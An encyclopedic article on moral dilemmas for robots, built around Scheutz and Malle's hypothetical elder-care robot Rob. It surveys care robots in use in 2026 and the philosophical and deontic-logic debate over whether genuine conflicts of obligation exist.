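# Moral dilemmas for robots and how conflicting obligations arise in care

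## Obligations, care robots and the case of Rob

A moral dilemma is a situation in which an agent has two obligations and can satisfy either one but not both. An obligation is something that morality requires an agent to do or not to do. Philosophers have mostly discussed such conflicts as they affect people, but researchers in robotics and machine ethics have since extended the discussion to robots. Many of their examples come from care work, where a carer answers to the patient, the family and whoever directs the treatment. A care robot is a robot that helps to look after people who are old, ill or disabled, at home or in an institution.

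### The case of Rob

*Think and Do the Right Thing*, a 2014 paper by Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, and Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, introduced one of the standard examples, an imagined elder-care robot named Rob. Rob works in the home of a largely immobile patient. It prepares food and feeds the patient, makes sure the patient takes the required medicine, and alerts a remote health care supervisor if the patient's condition gets worse. It must consult the supervisor before giving any medication. It must also provide the best possible care and keep the patient's pain as low as it can.

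One morning, after a very bad night, the patient is in excruciating pain. Rob detects the pain in the patient's face and offers to help find a more comfortable position in bed, but the patient asks for pain medication instead. Rob repeatedly tries to contact the supervisor for permission but cannot get through, perhaps because the wireless connection is down. Rob can either relieve the pain by giving the drug without the supervisor's permission, which breaks the rule requiring it, or follow the rule and leave the patient to suffer.

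Scheutz and Malle specify that the drug is appropriate and has no medical side effects, and that Rob knows this. The usual reason for asking a supervisor first, that a machine might give the wrong drug or too much of it, therefore has little force here, although the rule contains no exception for harmless drugs. Scheutz and Malle suggest that a human carer in Rob's place would consider how bad the pain was. The decision might also depend on the carer's empathy for the patient, willingness to ignore strict orders, and ability to justify the breach to the supervisor afterwards.

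Scheutz told an earlier version of the story in almost the same words in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*. In that version, Rob has only a "goal" of keeping pain low, while the version with Malle speaks of an obligation. The change matters because a robot with a goal and a rule faces only an obstacle, while a robot with two conflicting obligations will do something wrong, or at least fail to do something it ought to do, whichever option it takes.

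### Obligations, duties and principles

Ethicists classify actions using three basic terms. An action is obligatory if the agent must do it, forbidden if the agent must not do it, and permissible if it is not forbidden. Obligatory actions are normally permissible, but many permissible actions are optional. For example, Rob may play the patient some music but does nothing wrong if it doesn't. Scheutz and Malle count these three terms among the minimum that a morally competent robot must represent, and also restate Rob's predicament in deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition.

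Obligations differ in weight, and the British philosopher W. D. Ross gave the best-known account of how. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he argued that ordinary morality contains several basic duties that no single principle can replace. He listed duties of fidelity (keeping promises, telling the truth), reparation for one's own wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement, and non-maleficence (not injuring others). He called these prima facie duties. A prima facie duty binds unless a weightier duty overrides it, in which case the agent ought on balance to act against it. The all-things-considered obligation, which Ross called "duty proper", is what the agent ought to do after weighing every relevant duty.

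Ross's example was a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose. On the way, the person who made the promise has the chance to help the victims of a serious accident. Helping them overrides the promise, but the person should still feel some compunction about breaking it and owes the friend something to make up for it. Ross worried that the Latin term "prima facie" would mislead readers by suggesting a duty that only appears to exist at first sight. He meant a real moral consideration, which still counts when another duty overrides it.

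On this account, Rob has two prima facie duties, one to relieve pain and one to obtain permission. If relief is weightier, Rob ought to give the drug, but it still owes the supervisor an explanation. If permission is weightier, Rob ought to wait, but the patient's suffering remains a reason to keep calling. Ross offered no formula for deciding which duty is weightier. He thought the duty not to harm was generally more stringent than the duty to do good, but beyond a few such remarks he left the weighing to judgement about the particular case. People can accept this, but it is less help to someone who has to write the robot's program.

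Medical ethics has a shorter list of its own. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, and much of the writing on care robots uses them:

- Autonomy is a person's right to decide about their own body and life. A resident who does not want a bath this morning may refuse one.
- Beneficence is the duty to promote a person's health and welfare. A carer who sees that a patient has stopped drinking brings water and encourages the patient to drink it.
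- Non-maleficence is the duty not to cause harm. A carer does not lift a frail patient in a way that could break a bone.
- Justice is the duty to share benefits and burdens fairly. A night nurse does not spend the whole shift with the resident who complains loudest.

In engineering, "autonomy" has a separate meaning, a machine's ability to work unsupervised. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, used the four principles and a fifth, "explicability", to sort 248 publications. They counted an effect of a robot as an opportunity if it promoted a principle and as a hazard if it violated one. Where principles or claims conflicted, they called the question unsettled. One such question is when, if ever, a social robot may act to protect a person without their consent.

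### What care robots do in 2026

Rob cooks, feeds people, talks, reads faces, handles drugs and applies the rules about drugs. Machines in use or being tested in late 2026 do some of these things, usually one or two at a time and with people nearby.

Giving reminders is one of the more established tasks. O'Brien (2026), in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, reported on a New Hampshire couple who live with a wheeled robot they call Robbie. It is a Stretch 4, which sells for nearly $30,000, and a university laboratory is piloting it. The husband has dementia and a brain injury. Robbie prompts him to eat, drink, exercise and take his medicine, following a programmed protocol that hangs on the couple's wall. Some of its washing prompts start only once he has entered the bathroom. His wife now leaves him with the robot while she shops. Tabletop companions such as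 ElliQ also give reminders and check on a person's wellbeing. The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) announced in October that its researchers were recruiting older people to try ElliQ at home.

Other robots fetch and carry. A resident of a care centre in Wuzhen told Chen (2026), in *Wie Roboter den Alltag älterer Menschen verändern*, that robots there bring meals and medicines, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040*, described a trial at a hospital in Nagoya in which a wheeled humanoid carried dishes on a tray. Robots in a Shenzhen nursing home recite poems, lead tai chi and play Chinese chess with residents, according to Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *How large is China's companion robot market?*

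Physical care is harder. In a survey covered by The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026), 115 South Korean nursing home workers said the help they most wanted from robots was moving a person from bed to wheelchair. The same report mentions a feeding robot that American researchers placed in a home for a month. AIREC, a humanoid from Waseda University and its partners, has carried out the whole transfer from bed to wheelchair unaided in a laboratory. However, it was moving a 15-kilogram dummy with loosely fastened wrists and knees, and 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026) notes that the robot's shoulders are too weak for people over about 50 kilograms. It replays movements learned in simulation, so it is unclear how it would cope with a patient who shifts or resists. Sensors are still the everyday technology in Japanese residential homes, of which 66.7 per cent use bed sensors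 daily and 9.1 per cent use transfer aids, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026).

The machines closest to Rob in function are medicine dispensers, which look least like it. Finnish home care services use medicine robots, which are locked dispensers that stand in the client's home. Melkas, Judl and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainability of Digital Home Care and Health Care Services*, studied one region where 257 people, about 15 per cent of home care clients, had such a device in 2022. A care professional fills the device with one or two weeks of medicine. It offers each dose on time and alerts a professional if the client misses it, if the power fails or if somebody tries to break in. Medherent, an American dispenser for people with serious mental illness, works similarly. *Medication Dispensing Patterns Among Individuals With Serious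 Mental Illness* describes how pharmacy staff load it with two to four weeks of medicine and the client collects each dose within a scheduled two-hour window.

People set every dose in these dispensers in advance, so the device does not decide whether to give an extra one. Rob therefore remains hypothetical, as do the other cases in the literature in which a robot decides by its own assessment to give a drug, overrule a patient's refusal or hide something from a patient. The conflicts behind such cases are closer to current practice. A client who skips a pill may not want a nurse to know, but the Finnish devices raise the alarm anyway, because the designers of the service decided for all clients that health takes priority over the wish for privacy.

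Supervision is also more complicated in practice than in Rob's story. For *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 nursing assistants in Chengdu. Few had worked with a care robot, so they described what they expected rather than what they had experienced. One wondered whether she would have to watch the robot for malfunctions while caring for her residents. Another said that some residents cry out at the lightest touch, sometimes from pain and sometimes because they are in a bad mood and want attention. This assistant asked, "How would a smart care robot tell the difference?" Scheutz and Malle assume Rob can make this distinction by reading the patient's face.

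### Why a list of forbidden actions is not enough

Robot designers have long dealt with harm by building in precautions, such as stopping the machine before a collision or restarting a crashed subsystem. The philosopher James Moor called such machines implicit ethical agents, because the ethics lies in the design and the machine does no moral reasoning. Scheutz objects that designers can guard only against what they foresee. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner starts up with a cat sitting on it, and the frightened cat jumps off and sprains its ankle. The cleaner does not detect the harm, so it cannot learn from the mistake.

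The obvious repair is to give the robot a list of things it must never do. Scheutz follows this idea through a series of fixes. Suppose a robot has the rule "in situation S, do A", and A is morally impermissible in S. The designer adds a list of impermissible actions, ImpAct, and changes the rule so that the robot does A only if A is not on the list. Now the robot avoids A, but it may simply stand still, and standing still can be wrong as well, for instance when somebody needs help. So the designer puts "no action" on the list. That forces the robot towards some other action B, which may turn out to be impermissible too. A more general rule is then in order. The designer defines the permissible actions in S as those that are available and not on the list,

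PermAct(S) = {A : A is applicable in S and A ∉ ImpAct},

and has the robot choose whichever member of this set has the highest utility, utility being the number by which the robot's program ranks its options.

The rule works as long as PermAct(S), the set of permitted actions, has a member. If every applicable action is on the forbidden list, including inaction, the set is empty and the rule selects nothing. The robot then does nothing, which is also forbidden. Rob faces this situation in the morning, when it can either give the drug or withhold it. The rule about the supervisor forbids giving it and the duty to relieve pain forbids withholding it, so PermAct(S) is empty.

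Scheutz sees a problem with having the robot then ignore the list and take the action with the highest overall utility. An ordinary utility function, he says, measures how well an action serves the robot's task, and nothing guarantees that the action it ranks highest also does the least harm. He adds that some moral principles arguably hold whatever the utilities are, and cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's dictum that rights trump utility.

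Ranking the forbidden actions from bad to worse looks more promising. A robot with a complete ranking would always have a least bad option, so Rob would be able to act. But the ranking would have to settle every conflict in advance, and if Ross was right that the weight of a duty varies with the circumstances, no fixed order will be correct in every case. Withholding a painkiller, for example, is much more serious after a night like the one Rob's patient had than when a patient has a mild headache.

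That points to a "moral utility function", which would score each situation afresh and include moral benefits and costs. Scheutz doubts that this would solve the problem. The robot may not know how much harm each person could suffer, and finding out can be risky. He imagines a military transport robot, carrying wounded soldiers, that must detour into enemy territory to learn whether a rescue there is feasible. Time is also short in emergencies, and designers cannot compute the answers in advance because new situations keep arising.

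Scheutz's most interesting doubt concerns the mixing of moral and non-moral costs. Suppose a robot finds a severely wounded person and can either carry the person to hospital or call for help and wait. If the moral values stay the same and only the cost of energy changes, the robot carries the person when energy is cheap and waits when it is expensive, although intuitively the cost of energy should not decide the matter. A defender of utility functions can answer that human life should get an enormous weight. Yet energy sometimes does matter morally, as when the battery would run out halfway to the hospital. Scheutz concludes that the right way of combining the two kinds of cost may differ from one situation to the next, which is the problem that adding moral values to the function was supposed to solve.

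These difficulties of knowledge, time and design do not prove that a good moral utility function is impossible. Finally, Scheutz argues that even if engineers overcame them all, people would still disagree about the right action in some situations, so nobody could say which numbers the function ought to contain. He gives two examples, Rob and a self-driving car that can avoid a child only by crashing into an occupied parked car, and calls both moral dilemmas. He uses the term loosely, and says in a footnote that he does not want to be sidetracked by the debate over whether there are "genuine moral dilemmas".

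## What makes a conflict of obligations a moral dilemma

The debate that Scheutz leaves aside turns on the exact conditions for a moral dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives four:

- The agent ought to do A.
- The agent ought to do B.
- The agent can do A, and can do B.
- The agent cannot do both A and B.

In deontic logic, where O(A) means "A is obligatory" and ◊ means "it is possible that", these conditions are O(A), O(B), ◊A ∧ ◊B, and ¬◊(A ∧ B). Scheutz and Malle specify that the possibility is physical, so it depends on what the agent can do in the world as it is, with the wireless connection down.

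Both "oughts" have to express obligations, not just reasons. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *Moral Dilemmas*, calls a moral reason a requirement if failing to act on it without an adequate justification or excuse would be wrong. To check that there is a requirement on each side, he removes every reason for one option and asks whether it would then be wrong not to choose the other. Rob's case passes this test because giving a drug without permission would be wrong if the patient were comfortable, and leaving the patient in agony would be wrong if there were no rule about permission.

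The condition that the agent can do each action affects how we must describe Rob's obligations. Suppose that one of them is to obtain the supervisor's permission. Rob cannot do that while the connection is down, so the condition fails. Scheutz and Malle notice this and suggest that if "ought" implies "can", Rob has no obligation to obtain permission, and may then also drop the ban on giving the drug without permission. The last step does not follow, because Rob can still comply with the ban by leaving the drug in the cupboard, just as someone who cannot get a driving licence because the office is closed can still refrain from driving.

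The conflict is therefore between giving the drug and not giving it without permission, which is how Scheutz and Malle's formal version has it:

1. ¬permission → O(¬give)
2. pain → O(give)
3. ¬permission, and pain
4. So O(¬give) and O(give)

In this version, B is the negation of A, so Rob logically cannot do both. In most examples, the circumstances prevent the agent from doing both.

A genuine dilemma also requires that neither obligation override the other, a condition the Stanford Encyclopedia takes from Sinnott-Armstrong's 1988 book. Overriding is different from cancelling. If a friend releases someone from a promise, the promise no longer binds at all, whereas an overridden promise, as in Ross's example of the accident, keeps some of its force. Sinnott-Armstrong compares it to a physical force that a stronger one overcomes.

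### Three standard cases

The oldest standard example comes from Book I of Plato's *Republic*. A man takes charge of a friend's weapons, and the friend later goes mad and demands them back. Socrates says that the man ought not to return them. He needs only one exception, because he is attacking the idea that justice consists in telling the truth and paying back what one has received. But he also gets his companion to agree that the weapons are still "due to him in a sense". Ross would say something similar about a prima facie duty. The man still owes his friend the weapons, but the obligation to protect people from harm overrides that debt. The case meets the four conditions but fails the further one, so it is a moral dilemma only in the weaker sense. The man is also only temporarily unable to meet both obligations, since he can return the weapons once his friend has recovered.

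Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, described a pupil who asked him for advice during the war. The pupil's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, his father leaned towards collaboration, and his mother lived only for him. He could stay with her or leave for England to join the Free French Forces. Anything he did for his mother was sure to help her, but going to fight might achieve nothing, because he could end up waiting indefinitely in a camp in Spain or filling in forms in an office.

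The student could not both stay and go to fight. It is less clear that he could do either one on its own, since reaching the fighting was partly outside his control, and an obligation to try to join is more plausible than an obligation to fight. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports two views on whether either obligation overrides the other. Some people think the case is hard only because the consequences are uncertain. On this view, he ought to go if he were sure to make a difference to the war, and he ought to stay if he would make almost none. Others think the two obligations are equally weighty and would remain so even if he knew everything.

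In Sartre's own view, Christian doctrine tells the student to love his neighbour, but not whether he owes more to his mother or to his fellow fighters. Kant's principle that one must treat people as ends, and never merely as means, does not settle the choice either, because whichever side the student helps, he risks using the other as a means. Sartre's advice was "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent." A person who has to invent the answer is arguably not under two obligations, so on Sartre's reading the student may not be in a moral dilemma, although philosophers often cite his case as one.

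The third case comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard in a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live and which will die. If she refuses, both will die. She has the same obligation to each child and can save either, but not both. The Stanford Encyclopedia remarks that it makes no sense to say a principle overrides itself. But the same principle might favour one child if that child had a much better chance of surviving the camp. The case is so strong because Sophie seems to have equal reason to save each of them.

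Sophie's case is the best candidate of the three for a genuine dilemma. A philosopher who denies that it is one has to question the obligations themselves. In *Moral conflict and its structure*, Brink (1994) argues that an agent in an insoluble conflict has only one all-things-considered obligation, to satisfy one or the other of the conflicting prima facie obligations. On this account, Sophie ought to save one child or the other, and she meets that obligation whichever child she chooses.

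### Situations mistaken for dilemmas

Outside philosophy, people call almost any hard moral problem a dilemma. Often the problem is hard because someone does not know which of two duties is stronger, which Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, calls an epistemic dilemma. The agent may have to admit that any choice could turn out to be wrong, but it does not follow that every choice is wrong. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, makes the same point by comparison with history and physics, where there can be evidence for each of two rival hypotheses even though only one is correct. The comparison shows that one duty may be stronger even if the agent cannot tell which, but not that one always is.

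Clashes between duty and self-interest are different from moral dilemmas. In Sinnott-Armstrong's example, Ann would benefit from lying to a potential employer, so she has a prudential reason to lie and a moral reason not to. Kvalnes (2015), in *Moral Reasoning at Work*, calls such cases false dilemmas, because the person has a duty to do one thing and is merely tempted or under pressure to do another. A night carer who ought to check on a resident every hour but would rather sleep faces a false dilemma. The energy use that Scheutz discusses raises a similar issue for robots, since a clash between saving energy and relieving a patient's pain is a moral dilemma only if the energy use matters morally.

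A theory or a set of rules may also give no answer at all, which the philosopher Thomas Hill calls a gap. Suppose Rob's rules covered food, washing and scheduled medicine but not unscheduled painkillers. Rob would then have no instruction about the painkillers, whereas in the original story it has two that conflict. In both cases the robot may stop and look equally stuck. A designer can fill a gap by adding a rule, but when two rules conflict, the designer has to decide which takes priority or rewrite one of them.

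Finally, some hard choices are between goods that nobody is obliged to provide. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines Carol, who can help only one of two equally needy people. If she helps enough people at other times, she does nothing wrong by not helping one of these two, so she has no requirement to help either of them in particular. David is in a dilemma because he has made two promises, is required to keep each, and can keep only one. In care work the difference often depends on who has a claim. A nurse who has promised each of two residents a visit at three o'clock is in a dilemma like David's, but a volunteer with one free afternoon and two lonely neighbours is not, because neither neighbour has a claim to a visit.

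As David's case suggests, the definition does not depend on how painful a choice is. Sayre-McCord accepts that people face decisions that would damage any sane person, but asks whether they must also do something morally wrong. Two conflicting promises about visits could meet every condition without distressing anyone.

### Kinds of dilemma

In an obligation dilemma, two incompatible actions are each obligatory, while in a prohibition dilemma every available action is forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats Sartre's student as facing conflicting obligations and Sophie as facing conflicting prohibitions, since she is forbidden to choose either child for death and also forbidden to let both die.

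Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, argued that the case against the possibility of obligation dilemmas is much stronger than the case against the possibility of prohibition dilemmas. Vallentyne (1992), in *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality*, helps explain why by separating two meanings of "obligatory". An action is weakly obligatory if no alternative to it is permissible, and strongly obligatory if, in addition, the action itself is permissible. Two incompatible actions cannot both be strongly obligatory, because each would have to be permissible in itself and impermissible as an alternative to the other. They can both be weakly obligatory, but only when everything the agent could do is forbidden, which is a prohibition dilemma.

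Vallentyne thinks logic does not guarantee that at least one action is always permissible. His example is a club whose rules absolutely prohibit breaking a promise. A member who makes two conflicting promises will break the rules whatever they do. Earl Conee, a philosopher who holds that moral dilemmas are impossible, accepts this about clubs but argues that morality is different.

A robot's rules, like a club's, can conflict even if Conee is right that moral dilemmas are impossible. When every action in Scheutz's procedure is on the forbidden list, so that PermAct(S) is empty, the robot is in a prohibition dilemma relative to the rules its designers gave it. A robot halting because its rules conflict is therefore not evidence that moral obligations conflict.

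Cases like Sophie's, in which one principle generates both obligations, are called symmetrical. A designer cannot resolve them by ranking principles. Ranking "relieve pain" above "ask permission" settles Rob's original problem, rightly or wrongly, but does not determine which of two patients in equal pain a robot should help. Genuine dilemmas need not be symmetrical. Some philosophers argue that two different obligations can be incomparable, meaning that neither overrides the other and they are not equal either. A little extra weight on one side would decide between exactly equal obligations, but it might not decide between incomparable ones.

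Some dilemmas are the agent's own fault. McConnell describes someone who makes two promises knowing that they conflict, and he reserves the term "genuine moral dilemma" for predicaments that arise through no fault of the agent. He argues that a theory is not defective merely because people who have already done wrong face a dilemma. Hill objects that morality should still tell such people what to do next. It is not obvious which kind of dilemma a robot faces. Rob did nothing wrong to cause its dilemma, so the dilemma is imposed on it. But its designers wrote two rules without exceptions and could have foreseen a failed connection. If they are responsible for what Rob does, the dilemma looks self-imposed from their side.

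A dilemma may also involve several agents who can each do what they ought to do, but cannot all do so. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, takes an example from Sophocles' *Antigone*. Antigone ought to bury her brother, and Creon, the ruler of Thebes, ought to keep his word and preserve the peace by preventing the burial. Antigone may also face a dilemma of her own if she ought to obey Creon as well. In McConnell's everyday example, two parents, Sally and Frank, have each promised a daughter the same kind of doll for a birthday the next day, but the only shop in town that sells it has one left. He counts such a conflict as genuine only if the same moral system generates both obligations, which excludes two enemy soldiers who each follow their own side's code.

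McConnell thinks dilemmas for a single agent are the more serious problem for a moral theory, partly because nobody is in a position to choose what Sally and Frank do together. This reason may not apply to robots. Two care robots that each need the only hoist in a nursing home are like Sally and Frank if each follows its own program. If one scheduling program directs both, one person or system decides what they do together, and the case is closer to that of one agent who cannot keep two promises.

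### Changing the facts of Rob's case

In the original story the pain is excruciating, Rob knows that the drug is harmless, and nobody answers the call. The four conditions hold, so Rob is in a moral dilemma. Whether the dilemma is genuine depends on how much weight the permission rule has. If the rule exists only to prevent medical mistakes, relieving the pain overrides it here, and the case can be resolved in the same way as Plato's. The dilemma is genuine only if the rule has another basis that matters as much as the patient's agony. One possible basis is that people need to be able to rely on a machine never to make its own exceptions about drugs. This is a serious consideration, but it is hard to believe that it matters as much as relieving severe pain when the drug is known to be safe.

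Now suppose that the drug may interact with another medicine the patient takes. The rule then serves its purpose again, and the duty not to harm supports it. Rob ought to withhold the drug if the interaction is likely and dangerous, and probably ought to give it if the interaction is unlikely and minor. Between these extremes, Rob may not know which obligation is stronger, but uncertainty alone doesn't make the case a dilemma, and a pharmacist might be able to resolve it. The dilemma is genuine only if neither obligation would outweigh the other even when the exact risk and the severity of the pain were known. This version is more plausibly a genuine dilemma than the original, since the patient may suffer serious harm either way.

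If the pain is mild, the rule about permission is stronger and Rob ought to wait. There may not even be a conflict, because changing the patient's position might relieve a slight ache and let Rob satisfy both obligations. Scheutz and Malle's formal version does not allow for this. Its premise is that Rob ought to give the drug if the patient is in any pain, so a slight headache produces the same two obligations as severe pain.

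If the supervisor answers after ten minutes and agrees, there is no dilemma, because Rob can both respect the rule and relieve the pain. If the patient needed relief at once, there was a conflict for those ten minutes, but it was probably resolvable, since a short delay is usually acceptable when it lets a responsible person check the decision. During the wait, however, Rob does not know that the call will get through. Its situation seems the same as in the original story, so it cannot always tell whether it is in a dilemma. The supervisor might also answer and say no. Rob would then have to choose between relieving the pain and obeying an explicit refusal, which is harder to set aside than silence, especially if the supervisor knows something about the patient that Rob does not.

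In a symmetrical version of the case, Rob looks after a married couple who are in equal pain. The supervisor has approved the drug for both, but only one dose is left, and it is too small to divide. Rob has the same obligation to each of them and no reason to favour either. This version comes closest to a genuine dilemma by the test of overriding, yet it may not seem like one. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that when a rescuer can save only one of two drowning people, few would say that the rescuer does wrong no matter which one he or she saves. Many people would presumably judge Rob the same way, which fits Brink's view that the only obligation is to help one or the other.

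### The strict sense and the loose sense

Scheutz and Malle use the term "moral dilemma" in two senses. They first say that an agent in a dilemma ought, "all things considered", to do A and also ought, all things considered, to do B. They then note that philosophers disagree about whether such dilemmas exist, adopt what they call a practical position, and apply the term to any situation in which moral requirements conflict. Plato's case of the borrowed weapons is a dilemma in this looser sense. So is Rob's case when the pain is mild, provided that only the drug would relieve it.

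Questions about wrongdoing and blame require the strict sense. Sayre-McCord uses it to define a genuine dilemma as a situation in which agents do something wrong, and properly open to blame or guilt, whatever they do. If relief overrides the rule in Rob's case, giving the drug is right, and the supervisor has no grounds for condemning it.

If an all-things-considered obligation is whatever remains after every duty has been weighed, it seems that two could never conflict, and so defining dilemmas by such obligations would rule them out. Sinnott-Armstrong's wording, that neither requirement overrides the other, leaves the question more open. The choice of definition affects who counts as believing in dilemmas. Brink accepts that some conflicts between prima facie obligations are insoluble but denies that these are dilemmas, because he defines dilemmas by all-things-considered obligations. For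 Sinnott-Armstrong, an unresolvable conflict between requirements is already a dilemma. They disagree partly about a word but also, more importantly, about whether an agent who does one of the two things has failed to do something required.

The loose sense is more useful to people who build robots. A robot has to notice that two obligations conflict before it can weigh them, and it can tell whether the dilemma is genuine only after weighing them. Resolvable conflicts also still have to be resolved, and a robot that stops working when it meets one doesn't help the patient. But the loose sense makes dilemmas very common. Scheutz and Malle argue that when doing an action and not doing it would both harm somebody, a robot is in a dilemma as soon as it is ordered to do the action or refrain from it. A flu injection hurts a little, and missing it can lead to a serious illness, so by this standard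 a robot ordered to give one faces a moral dilemma, even when the patient wants the injection and hardly anyone would doubt that the robot should give it.

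## Whether genuine dilemmas are possible

Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory does not allow genuine dilemmas, and philosophers began to challenge this assumption seriously only about sixty years ago. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of the debate since then has concerned two short proofs. Each starts with a description of a dilemma, adds principles about obligation that look obvious, and derives a contradiction. Anyone who believes in genuine dilemmas therefore has to reject at least one of the principles, while those who keep them all have to explain why cases like Sophie's only look like genuine dilemmas.

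Besides O(A) and ◊, the proofs use P(A) for "A is permissible", □ for "necessarily", ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if ... then". Necessity and possibility are both physical here.

### Conflicting obligations are not a contradiction

A contradiction consists of a statement and its denial. O(A) means that A is obligatory, and its denial, ¬O(A), means that A is not obligatory. O(B) is a different statement from ¬O(A), even when the agent cannot do both A and B. So is O(¬A), which means that the agent is obliged to refrain from A. Without further principles, O(A) and O(¬A) can both be true, much as someone can want to leave a party and also want not to leave it.

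Ruth Barcan Marcus, an American logician, made a similar point about whole codes of rules in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980). She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world where people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises there. The Stanford Encyclopedia applies her test to criminal defence lawyers, who must keep their clients' confidences but must also tell the court when a client commits perjury. These duties often conflict, but they are consistent because they would not conflict in a world where clients never lied under oath. Rob's rules also pass, because Rob could obey both in a world where the supervisor always answered and agreed. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) quotes the British philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a man who thinks that he ought not to take part in any blood sport and that he ought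 to go foxhunting. This example fails the test because the man could not do both things he thinks he should in any possible world.

A moral code can easily pass Marcus's test and still not help a lawyer whose client has just lied to the court. Opponents of dilemmas want a moral theory to guide action as well as be consistent in her sense. It should classify each option as forbidden, permissible or obligatory, and a theory that makes two incompatible actions obligatory gives the agent conflicting guidance. Greenspan (1983) reports Marcus's reply that a code can still guide action if it includes a second-order principle that agents should avoid situations of conflict. In Rob's case, the designers could follow this principle by installing a second phone line, or the supervisor could approve a painkiller in the evening in case the night went badly. Both measures have to be taken in advance, so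 neither helps Rob once it is morning and the line is dead.

### The argument from deontic consistency

One of the two proofs relies on these principles:

- Deontic consistency: O(A) → ¬O(¬A). If an action is obligatory, refraining from it is not.
- Inheritance: □(A → B) → (O(A) → O(B)). If doing A necessarily involves B, and A is obligatory, then B is obligatory too.

The first three lines below describe a dilemma, and the rest follow from them.

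1. O(A)
2. O(B)
3. ¬◊(A ∧ B)
4. □(B → ¬A), from 3
5. O(¬A), from 2 and 4 by inheritance
6. ¬O(¬A), from 1 by deontic consistency

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other. For example, the nurse has promised each of two residents a visit at three o'clock. She ought to visit the second resident, which necessarily involves not visiting the first, so by inheritance she ought not to visit the first. But her promise to the first resident also obliges her to make that visit, so it is both obligatory and forbidden.

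Deontic consistency is hard to give up because it follows from two simpler principles, that whatever is obligatory is permissible, O(A) → P(A), and that an action is permissible exactly when refraining from it is not obligatory, P(A) ↔ ¬O(¬A). Brink, one of the few philosophers to have given this proof due attention, regards both principles as conceptual truths and denies that there are dilemmas. Even the logician E. J. Lemmon, who believed in dilemmas, wrote that a deontic logic without deontic consistency would contain nothing but truisms and paradoxes. One way to do without it is to accept Vallentyne's weakly obligatory actions, which need not be permissible, but this helps only people who believe in prohibition dilemmas.

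Defenders of dilemmas more often reject inheritance, the principle that if something ought to be the case, so ought whatever it necessarily implies. Logicians have doubted this principle since the Middle Ages. Gabbay, Horty and colleagues' *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2013) includes a counterexample adapted from the theologian Stephen Langton. A man can visit his sick father only if the father is sick. The man ought to visit him, but it does not follow that the father ought to be sick. Scheutz and Malle use inheritance to show how an order can create a dilemma for a robot. If a robot ought to obey an order, and obeying will necessarily harm somebody, then it ought to cause harm, although it also ought not to. By the same reasoning, a nurse who ought to give an injection ought to hurt the patient, which is at best an odd description of her duty.

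Van Fraassen (1972), in *The Logic of Conditional Obligation*, defends a version of inheritance against a puzzle like Langton's. Benjamin has robbed Robert, and Arthur ought to bandage Robert's wounds. Bandaging the man whom Benjamin robbed implies that Benjamin robbed someone, so it seems that Benjamin ought to have robbed someone. Van Fraassen replies that Arthur's obligation is conditional on the robbery, so it implies nothing about whether the robbery ought to have happened. The same reply works for the sick father, because his illness is a background fact that the son's visit doesn't bring about. The proof against dilemmas doesn't depend on such a background fact, because the nurse's own choice to visit one resident prevents her from visiting the other. The medieval counterexample therefore does little to weaken the proof, although the injection is still awkward for inheritance.

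In *Moral Dilemmas and the Logic of Obligation* (2002), John Holbo suggests accepting all the principles, but only for ideal worlds. In the real world, they would then be rules of thumb that encourage an agent facing a conflict to look for a permissible option, though there may not be one.

### The argument from "ought implies can"

The better-known proof uses a different pair of principles:

- "Ought implies can": O(A) → ◊A. An agent is obliged to do only what it can do.
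- Agglomeration: (O(A) ∧ O(B)) → O(A ∧ B). An agent who ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both.

It begins from the same description of a dilemma:

1. O(A)
2. O(B)
3. ¬◊(A ∧ B)
4. O(A ∧ B), from 1 and 2 by agglomeration
5. ¬O(A ∧ B), from 3 by "ought implies can"

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. McConnell gives two reasons for accepting agglomeration. First, it seems natural that someone who ought to do each of several things ought to do all of them. Second, obligation resembles necessity, and if A and B are each necessary, then A ∧ B is necessary. He concludes that the belief in dilemmas is the easiest of the three claims to give up. Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman also reject dilemmas, on the stronger ground that the principles in the proofs are true by virtue of the concepts involved.

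Lemmon instead took dilemmas to be counterexamples to "ought implies can". On this view, the nurse really ought to make both visits, although she cannot. But if dilemmas are the only reason to reject the principle, an opponent can just as well reject dilemmas because the principle is true. Sinnott-Armstrong looked for independent reasons to reject it. In *"Ought" Conversationally Implies "Can"* (1984), he describes Adams, who promises to meet Brown at six o'clock but first goes to a film that he knows will make him miss the meeting. If "ought" implied "can", Adams would cancel his obligation just by going to the cinema. Defenders of the principle can answer that the obligation did lapse, but that Adams had already done wrong by going.

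Williams kept "ought implies can" and gave up agglomeration in his 1965 essay *Ethical consistency*. He observed that people who know they are in a conflict think they ought to do each of two things, but not that they ought to do both. They can also do each but not both. Marcus's example of a doctor who ought to save each of two patients but cannot save both has the same form, so Marcus does not need to say that the doctor ought to do the impossible.

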